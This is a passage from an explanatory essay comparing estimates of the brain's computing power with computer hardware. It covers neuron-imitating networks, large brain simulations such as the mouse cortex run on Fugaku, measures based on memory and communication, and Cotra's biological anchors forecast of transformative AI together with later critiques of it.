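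A rough calculation shows why the 2021 result appeared to confirm the figure of 10^21. A network with 1 million to 10 million parameters that uses each of them once every millisecond performs 10^9 to 10^10 multiplications per second. Simulating the brain with one such network for each of its 10^11 neurons would take 10^20 to 10^21 multiplications per second.

The 2023 paper matched the same kind of detailed neuron model, also to the millisecond, with only a few thousand parameters. Its artificial neuron keeps track of recent inputs through internal memory values that gradually fade. The convolutional network had no such memory, so it had to reprocess a stretch of past inputs for each prediction. By the same rough calculation, the smaller model lowers the requirement for the brain to a few times 10^17.

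The estimate fell about a thousandfold because somebody designed a better network to copy the same neuron. This is good evidence that the size of the 2021 network doesn't measure how much a neuron computes. The size of a network that successfully imitates a neuron gives only an upper limit on that computation, as with the networks that imitate the retina.

Even a few times 10^17 is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, and more than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells with about 15 inputs each. But the figure could also be too low, because all these networks copied a computer model and so leave out whatever it leaves out. Matching a neuron's spikes also doesn't account for the slow changes by which the neuron learns.

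Artificial networks can also reduce the computation that detailed simulations need. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, from 2022, replaced the conventional simulation of the neuron with a network that has memory. The network reproduced the neuron's extra response to inputs that arrive close together, without calculating the current in every compartment.

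### Whether AI needs the biology

Dettmers discussed an objection he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that intelligent machines might not need most of the brain's details. A bird's flight is extremely complicated, yet engineers built aeroplanes from a fairly simple account of how air flows around a wing. Dettmers saw some truth in this but thought it did not settle which details could be omitted. He called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's while nobody understood how the brain learns.

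He also argued that evolution must have made the brain very efficient, because it uses so much energy and our ancestors had limited food. But evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and something a cell does easily can take a computer a huge number of operations to copy. Mental arithmetic is an extreme example. If a person takes ten seconds to add two long numbers, simulating their brain for that time at 10^21 operations per second would take 10^22 operations, while a computer can add the numbers directly with one.

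Most of what people do has no shortcut that good, and for many tasks nobody has found one. Dettmers complained that nobody can disprove in advance that such shortcuts exist, and that the only way to prove it is to find them. This is true, but his own claim has the same weakness, since no amount of biological detail can prove that a simpler program would fail. The question has to be settled one task at a time. Dettmers accepted that artificial networks were already better than people at naming the objects in isolated pictures, though he denied that this amounted to human vision.

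The high figures are much more relevant to copying a particular person. Kurzweil also allowed far more computing for that than for matching human abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for such a copy, so a forecaster who uses their 10^22 as the threshold for human-level AI is assuming that AI has to be built by copying a brain.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have now run simulations large enough to compare with these estimates. The most detailed of the very large ones models the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who led the project with Tadashi Yamazaki, told GeekWire that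 each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the computer took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

Two older simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom describe help put this in perspective:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 ordinary processors | About 4 million |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million, with 6 compartments each | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
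| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million, with hundreds of compartments each | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 |

The number of neurons in a simulation is, by itself, a poor measure of progress. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it took 50 days to simulate one second. The program also regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, which makes the method unsuitable for copying a real brain, whose particular connections matter.

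Both ends of the table roughly agree with the roadmap. If Izhikevich's 27 processors, running at 3 billion cycles per second, did one operation per cycle, simulating the same network in real time would take about 3.5 × 10^17 operations per second. That is close to the roadmap's figure of 10^18 for spiking neurons.

Fugaku's top speed is 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the mouse cortex simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, so each simulated second took at most 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Scaling from 10 million neurons to the 21 billion in the human cortex gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's level 5. The true requirement is probably lower because programs rarely use a supercomputer's full speed, but 10^14 is unlikely to be enough to simulate neurons in this much detail.

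Simpler neurons make larger networks possible. A model built in Shanghai has 86 billion simulated neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, perhaps a tenth of the number of synapses in a human brain. In Germany, researchers using the supercomputer JUPITER have shown that a spiking network could scale to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism reported that they had shown the network would run on the machine but had not yet run the full simulation, so there is no slowdown figure to compare with Fugaku's. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, said that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones".

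The mouse model produces activity that researchers can compare with recordings, and its makers hope to use it to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. But it does not behave like a mouse. It cannot learn, because its connections do not change with experience. It also lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation can run successfully and still be wrong or leave things out.

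Dettmers had made a related complaint in 2015, that a simulation can reproduce the brain's overall pattern of activity without that activity accomplishing anything. He suggested testing whether a simulated visual system could recognise pictures, which would provide some evidence of progress toward AI. None of the results reported for the mouse cortex comes from a test of that kind.

### What holds the simulations back

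In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of raw computing power and of money for large-scale scanning was most likely to delay large simulations. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the main hardware problems for brains the size of a mammal's are now holding the model in memory and moving data between processors. They considered the shortage of biological data more fundamental than either.

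The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers had mapped its wiring by 1986. Simulating all of them at the 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron that the roadmap's level 5 implies takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which a single graphics processor can supply. Yet the best models reproduce only specific behaviours of the worm, so the obstacle cannot be a lack of computing power.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but often not how strongly, or how each cell responds to its inputs. To find out, researchers need recordings of the neurons at work, preferably from the animal that was mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Several models may also fit the same recordings, so researchers need experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what changes.

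Maps are getting cheaper but are still expensive for large brains. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and the human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which price a human map would still cost nearly $100 billion.

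Computing power remains an obstacle for detailed models of bigger brains. Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. If running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, each second of the monkey's brain activity would take more than five hours to simulate. Simulating a human cortex in that much detail in real time could take as much computing power as 70,000 Fugakus. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away".

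Better data would also help settle the threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can collect data on the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same animal and find out which details a faithful model can leave out. Such experiments could show whether simulating a brain requires level 4 or level 6 detail. The roadmap's figures for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

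## Measuring communication and memory instead of arithmetic

A count of operations per second leaves out how quickly a machine can fetch the numbers it works on. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. In most computers the processor and memory are separate, so a chip has to fetch each number before doing arithmetic on it, and it often sits idle while it waits. A brain and a computer could therefore do the same number of operations per second and still differ enormously in speed on jobs that involve moving a lot of data.

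Supercomputers already differ in how fast their memory is relative to their arithmetic. On the standard test of arithmetic, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, at 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about four times Fugaku's speed. Another test, HPCG, does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so the score depends mostly on memory. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), El Capitan is only 9 percent faster than Fugaku on this test, and runs at less than 1 percent of its speed on the arithmetic test.

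### The brain in traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by communication. Its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from the supercomputer benchmark Graph 500. The benchmark builds a huge random graph, which is a set of points joined by links, or edges, and picks 64 starting points. From each one it visits every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on until it can reach no more. The score is the number of links covered per second. The program does hardly any arithmetic, so its speed depends on how fast the machine can look up scattered places in memory and pass messages between processors.

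A brain cannot run this program, but neurons and synapses also form a graph. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed, and multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 2 |
| TEPS | 0.18 × 10^14 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Cost per hour in 2015 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
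| Year when the cost reaches $100 an hour | 2022 | 2028 |

The costs assume $0.26 an hour for a billion TEPS. To estimate the dates, AI Impacts guessed that TEPS would become ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, it would take about seven to thirteen years for a machine to compete with a person who costs $100 an hour.

AI Impacts presented measuring communication as a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's computation, but on the brain's side it is hardly independent, because it uses the same inputs as a mechanistic estimate with one operation per spike. It does avoid the largest uncertainty in those estimates, which was how many operations to count per spike. Carlsmith later considered communication as one way of estimating the brain's FLOP/s.

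The difficulty then becomes whether following a link is equivalent to a spike crossing a synapse. One of the people who made the estimate expected the two to differ in information by less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can signal adds only one bit to each message. But the count ignores all communication inside neurons, so AI Impacts described it as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing.

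The graphs also differ in size and structure. The largest benchmark graph had about 2 × 10^12 points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand connections each, which gives it five to nine times as many links. But many of the brain's connections are short, which should make them easier to follow than random ones. The benchmark score also overstates how many links a machine follows. It counts every link in the part of the graph searched, even though a clever program skips many links to points it has already reached, whereas a brain simulation has to deliver every spike.

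AI Impacts gave several reasons to expect communication to be the main constraint. As a computer gets larger, the number of connections it needs grows faster than the number of processors. The brain also uses at least a tenth of its energy for communication, and much of its mass is wiring. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if evolution divided the brain's resources efficiently, an extra calorie would help about as much in one part as in another. Heavy use of resources for wiring therefore does not show that wiring limits the brain.

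### How the TEPS forecast has fared

The fastest machine on the November 2014 Graph500 list, Sequoia, reached about 0.24 × 10^14 TEPS, which is above the low estimate for the brain. Graph500 has since listed Fugaku at 1.39 × 10^14, nearly eight times the low estimate but less than a quarter of the high one.

The rankings suggest that the cost of TEPS has fallen much faster than top speeds have risen, although they do not list prices. A machine in Wuhan got 83 percent of Fugaku's score with 252 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. Fugaku used 152,064 nodes, though each was far smaller.

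Smaller graphs give an even more favourable result. The leading entry in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, is a single node that reached 1,845 billion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten such nodes would match the low estimate for the brain, and about 350 would match the high one. A budget of $100 an hour comes to $2.6 million over three years, or roughly $270,000 per node for the low estimate and $7,600 for the high one. Matching the low estimate looks easily affordable, and matching the high one may be close to affordable.

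However, that node searched a graph of 67 million points and about a billion links, 100,000 times fewer links than the brain has. A graph that small fits in one node's fast memory. A brain-sized graph would be spread over hundreds of nodes, and many of its links would lead from one node to another, which take much longer to follow. The forecast of $100 an hour by 2022 to 2028 is therefore plausible, but these results do not confirm it.

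### DeepSouth's synaptic operations

Engineers who build neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, measure speed in synaptic operations per second, a unit much like TEPS. A synaptic operation usually means processing one spike at one synapse. In December 2023, researchers in Sydney announced DeepSouth, a neuromorphic supercomputer that they expected to have running by April 2024. Western Sydney University's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* gives DeepSouth's planned speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations per second and describes this as comparable to the brain's rate.

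The announcement does not define a synaptic operation. If the term has its usual meaning, 2.28 × 10^14 per second falls inside AI Impacts' range and is enough to process about one spike per second at every synapse in the brain. But the same announcement puts the brain at 10^18 mathematical operations per second, about 4,400 times DeepSouth's rating. For both comparisons to hold, each synaptic operation would have to equal about 4,400 mathematical ones, whereas Carlsmith allows at most 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse. Whether DeepSouth rivals a brain therefore depends on which of the university's two figures for the brain one uses.

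DeepSouth's design uses commercial chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so researchers can try different neuron models and learning rules. More elaborate models would presumably reduce the number of spikes the machine can process. DatacenterDynamics noted at the time that the team had shared little information about the hardware. The figure of 228 trillion is a target from before the machine was due to run, so it deserves less weight than a measured result such as Fugaku's.

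### Reading a hundred trillion synapses

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Suppose a program stores the strength of each of 10^14 synapses in one byte and reads all of them ten times a second, doing one multiplication and one addition for each synapse each time. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, can read about 8 terabytes (8 × 10^12 bytes) a second, and can do more than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision.

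| What the program needs | Amount | B200 chips required |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading from memory | 10^15 bytes per second | 125 |
| Storage | 10^14 bytes | About 520 |

A single chip can do the arithmetic, but reading the synapses takes 125 chips and storing them takes about 520. Together, 520 chips can read their whole memory about 40 times a second, so reading is no longer a problem. Moravec expected a computer to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, but the B200 has about one byte for every 10,000 FLOP/s.

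One byte per synapse may also be too little. A simulation with irregular wiring has to record where each connection leads, and identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five more bytes. AI models usually don't need to store this information because their connections follow a regular pattern. Synapses may also be the wrong thing to count. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists evidence against the usual view that synapses hold long-term memories. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small bumps that carry synapses last only about two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime. Cook's alternative, that the cell nucleus stores memories, is speculative.

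A program could read far less data, because a synapse has little to do until a spike arrives. If neurons average one spike per second, the program has to read only 10^14 bytes per second, which 13 chips can manage. Mixture-of-experts AI models save work in a similar way, by using only part of the model for each word. The program still has to store the inactive synapses. It also has to deliver each spike's effects to about a thousand neurons, which may be spread across many chips, and this is the kind of work that Graph 500 tests.

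Companies that run AI models reduce reading from memory even further by serving many users at once. The chip reads part of the model and applies it to a hundred conversations before reading the next part, so each user accounts for a hundredth of the reading. A hundred copies of one simulated brain could share readings in the same way, at 10^13 bytes per second each. Storage per copy would fall too, although each copy would need its own record of its neurons' activity. This works only while the synapses stay the same in every copy. If each copy learns from its own experience, its synapses soon have to be stored and read separately.

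The two savings do not multiply. With ten readings a second and each neuron spiking once a second, about a tenth of the neurons are active at each reading. But different neurons are active in different copies, so nearly every neuron is active in at least one of a hundred copies, and the chips still have to read almost everything. Sharing therefore cuts the reading per brain a hundredfold, not a thousandfold.

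### Ten bits per second

A person's actions convey very little information per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates how much information people handle in various tasks, counting only differences that change the result. How hard a typist hits a key, for example, doesn't count because the text stays the same. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

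Slow fingers do not explain the result, because people also take in information slowly. In one blindfolded Rubik's cube contest, the solver studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. There are about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. The record for memorising binary digits is equivalent to 4.9 bits per second, and the record for memorising a deck of cards is equivalent to 17.7. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognise objects at 30 to 50, but all these rates are far below the rate at which the senses collect information.

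Zheng and Meister put that rate at 1.6 billion bits per second for the light-sensitive cells of one eye. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, also traces the reduction from eye to mind, with quite different numbers:

| Stage | Bits per second, Zheng and Meister | Bits per second, *The restless brain* |
|---|---|---|
| At the retina | 1.6 × 10^9 | 10^10 |
| Leaving the eye | Up to 10^8 | 10^6 |
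| Reaching the visual cortex | Not given | 10^4 |
| Behaviour or awareness | 10 | 100 or less |

The two estimates for the optic nerve differ a hundredfold because they assume different data rates for each of its million fibres. Zheng and Meister assumed strong stimulation, with 50 spikes a second and two bits per spike, or 100 bits per second per fibre. The review's figure amounts to one bit per second per fibre.

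The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate" (Zimmer, 2024), though he accepted the figure of 10 bits per second for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, from 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The calculation treats the joints as independent, which they are not, but it supports Sauerbrei's point. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes the 10 bits as the slowest and most compressed part of the system. Deciding to turn one face of a Rubik's cube takes few bits, but gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and correcting the movement by touch involve a great deal of signalling that the measure leaves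 out.

The brain has no single throughput to compare with a computer's. The rate is billions of bits per second at the eye and about ten in a typist's choices, and neither figure is enough to calculate how many operations are needed in between. In chess, for example, a player choosing among 35 legal moves conveys about five bits, yet Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to make that choice. A low rate of output is therefore compatible with a threshold of 10^14 operations per second, or with one a thousand times higher or lower.

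The finding has larger implications for memory. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years, and the human genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compared this with the roughly 50 terabytes needed to specify every synapse at five bits each, and concluded that the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage as it needs. They acknowledged that unconscious learning could add more, but knew of no convincing account of how. If they are right, everything that makes one brain different from another would fit easily in the memory of one B200. But nobody knows how to run a brain in that compressed form, and a program that had to unpack it into 10^14 separate synapses would still need the 520 chips.

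## From running a brain to training one: Cotra's biological anchors forecast

Published thresholds differ by so many orders of magnitude that choosing any one is hard to defend. Some forecasters have instead given each possible value a probability. The Uncertain Future, an online calculator from about 2008, asked users to estimate how much computing power a brain simulation would need by dragging a bell curve along a scale. They could also load a curve representing a well-known author's view. The curve for Kurzweil had about two thirds of its probability between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second. Bostrom's had the same share between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^22, so the two ranges did not overlap. Bostrom's curve was much higher than the thresholds he used in 1998 because it came from scaling up Blue Brain, a detailed simulation of 10,000 cortical neurons.

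In March 2019 the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, how many FLOP/s human-level AI would need.

Both questions are about how fast a finished machine has to run. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) instead used the total computing needed to train the machine as the threshold. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

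### From the brain's speed to a training total

Cotra's main calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the speed of the brain. Cotra's central figure was 10^15 FLOP/s, based on Carlsmith's investigation. She assumed that AI designs of 2020 were about ten times less efficient than the brain, so her model needs 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second". That is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.
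2. Work out the model's size. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP each time it uses one of its parameters. Cotra expected the model to use each parameter between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Estimate the training data. In existing networks, the number of examples needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.8.
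4. Multiply the FLOP per subjective second by the length of each example in subjective seconds, and by the number of examples.

Suppose the model needs about one example per parameter and each example lasts 32 seconds. The total is then:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 10^32 FLOP

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, it takes almost no time. For one that answers customer service calls, it might take until the end of the call, though usually the right reply depends only on what the customer has just said. Cotra also thought transformative AI might need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. If a skill takes months to master, a single test of whether the model has become a better learner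 could also take months. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

An error in the estimate of the brain's speed is nearly squared in this calculation, because a model that performs more operations per second also has more parameters and therefore needs more data. Using Moravec's 10^14 instead of 10^15 reduces the training total about 60-fold. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, and the training totals calculated from it span seven.

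### The anchors and their weights

Cotra split the calculation into three versions, with short, medium and long horizons. She added three other ways of estimating the total computation for training from biology, for a total of six "biological anchors", and gave each a probability. The medians here come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The probabilities come from Cotra's report.

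| Anchor | What sets the training total | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
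| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a newborn into a fully productive adult:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then raised this a thousandfold, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another was a brief comparison of human inventions with their counterparts in nature by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It suggested that people typically need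 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources as nature to manufacture something, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run it.

The last step, which raised the median from 10^27 to about 10^28, relied on an economic argument. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computing, or a few orders of magnitude more, could produce transformative AI, a rich company would already have bought it. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 and assigned lower probability to those up to 10^27. This reasoning works only if companies knew what they could get for the money. Cotra acknowledged that markets are not always efficient, but still counted the argument as major evidence against the lifetime anchor.

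For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She treated the typical ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, doing 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP/s, more than all living humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each, for a total of 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

She meant this as a very generous allowance, and gave a 90 percent chance that this much computing or less would be enough with 2020 methods. Evolution was inefficient, because populations were as large as their habitats could support and luck often determined which animals survived. But the total covers only nervous systems, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether it can serve as an upper limit, because a developer repeating evolution would also have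 to simulate the animals' environment.

The genome anchor assumes that training has to find only as much information as the genome stores, about 750 million bytes. Cotra checked this assumption against mice, whose genome is about the same size. If the anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly should cost only a little over $2 million. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

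### Setting the total against a budget

At the price Cotra gave for AlphaStar, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would therefore have cost about $300 quadrillion, thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year. Three trends would have to close the gap:

- The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
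- The computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.
- Spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's annual output.

Cotra combined these trends with the weighted anchors and estimated an 8 percent chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. Most of the remaining probability was for cases in which training would take more computation than anyone could afford this century.

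In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research. She now thought a model would only need to automate most of the work of developing AI, since the resulting systems would soon help to produce the rest. This also made short horizons more likely, because a developer can find out quickly whether a piece of code runs. She had also underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. None of these changes came from a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

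### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the study of risks from advanced AI, attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI). He counted Moravec's 1988 forecast among the earlier failed attempts to predict human-level AI from biology. In his view, the amount of computing an AI needs depends on how its builders make it, not on anything about the brain. He also expected researchers to find new methods before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant.

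The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He noted that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra but gave few numbers beyond a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. In a passage reposted as *Bio Anchors*, Alexander paraphrased Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate that put AGI 30 years away.

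Moravec's example only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Moravec's dates did slip, but mostly because he was wrong about budgets. Yudkowsky's causal argument is stronger. A biological figure can show that some amount of computing was enough for evolution or for a child, but it can't show how much a different process needs. To get from one to the other, Cotra assumed that human inventions fall short of nature by a similar factor in different fields, and her only support for this was Christiano's short comparison.

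In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's method the most informative forecast he knew. In a later post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful. He argued that training one enormous model by brute force is an expensive way to get transformative AI, so if it would work at all, the date when someone can afford the training is a rough latest date, and a better idea would only bring the AI sooner.

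On this reading, transformative AI could arrive well before 2050 without proving the method wrong. Carlsmith drew the same distinction between "enough" and "necessary" with his bridge. But Cotra also published a median, and people used it as one. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky claimed that the 30-year figure had guided Open Philanthropy's funding at the expense of people who expected AI sooner. A commenter who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded agreed that the organisation had roughly that median in 2020. He doubted that it much affected grants for technical research, since most people prefer to prepare for early arrival, when their work could make more difference.

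### Training runs that have passed a lifetime

Developers have now trained models with more computing than the lifetime anchor specifies. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or two and a half lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 lifetimes, or 16,000 years of one brain's computing.

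The unadjusted anchor still fails with other estimates of the brain's computing power. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, a lifetime comes to 10^23 operations, and training AlphaStar had already used that many in 2019. At 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 operations, and training Grok 4 used five times as many. Grok 4 has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough with the training methods used so far. It could be enough with better methods, because children learn with that much, though evolution has already shaped their brains.

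Cotra's adjusted version allowed for this. Her median for the lifetime anchor was 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and it rose to 10^28 after she lowered the probability of the smaller amounts of compute. Grok 4 used half of 10^27 FLOP, but its developers also had five more years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4 was equivalent to a 2020 training run of about 10^29 FLOP. That is above both medians, which counts against the lifetime anchor, but it is still hundreds of times less than the short-horizon median.

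A rival approach from 2022 compares the total computing that went into training each brain or AI system, without using horizon lengths, to see whether systems with similar totals have similar abilities. The estimate for a honey bee's brain is about 10^17 operations, close to the 5 × 10^17 for AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognised objects in photographs. The estimate for the parts of the human brain that handle language is 10^24, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. For a whole human brain it is 10^25, which is ten times Cotra's figure for a lifetime and one-fiftieth of the total for Grok 4.

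This method is attractive because it can be checked against many brains and machines, while Cotra's has only the human brain. But deciding which abilities are equivalent is much harder than adding up operations. By this count, VPT, an OpenAI program that plays the video game Minecraft, had about 25 times the training of a cat's brain. VPT can craft a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long sequence of steps that a cat could probably never learn, but it has no way to do anything like responding to an owner's commands, which a cat can learn. The forecast's author at first also rated VPT equal to expert human players, then withdrew the claim when an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected. Moravec had the same difficulty with his housefly and his road-following robot.

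### Which input was wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that Cotra got most things right but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She correctly expected bigger training runs to keep producing better AI, and her estimates for spending and the price of computing were close. But she expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, while later research put the figure at 200 percent, a threefold gain.

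Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not practise on a goal that nobody had reached. Alexander thinks the study was the bigger problem, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more good ideas remain to be found.

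The arithmetic supports him. Halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 percent a year, so even without Cotra's adjustment the study would have given a rate far below 200 percent. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34. "Effective compute" is the computing in the largest training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows at a steady rate, it reaches the anchor in these years:

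| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Year it reaches 3 × 10^34 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, as Alexander reports them | 3.6-fold | 2041 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving at the AlexNet rate | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving threefold | 8.3-fold | 2032 |
| All of Epoch AI's later figures | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave some weight to higher anchors. In a fuller calculation from 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a successor to Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. The result was 2030, which agrees well with the last row.

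The estimate of the brain's computing power matters little compared with the rate of algorithmic progress. Replacing 10^15 with Moravec's 10^14 brings the date in the first row forward by about three years and the date in the last row by less than two. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by nine years. Alexander similarly found that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result.

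The commenter who answered Yudkowsky in 2025 thought the 2050 date was too late mainly because Cotra had left out a different factor, the help that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. When Davidson added this effect in 2023, his median came out at 2043 instead of 2053. But Alexander points out that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by 2026, so this effect cannot explain why progress up to then was faster than Cotra expected.

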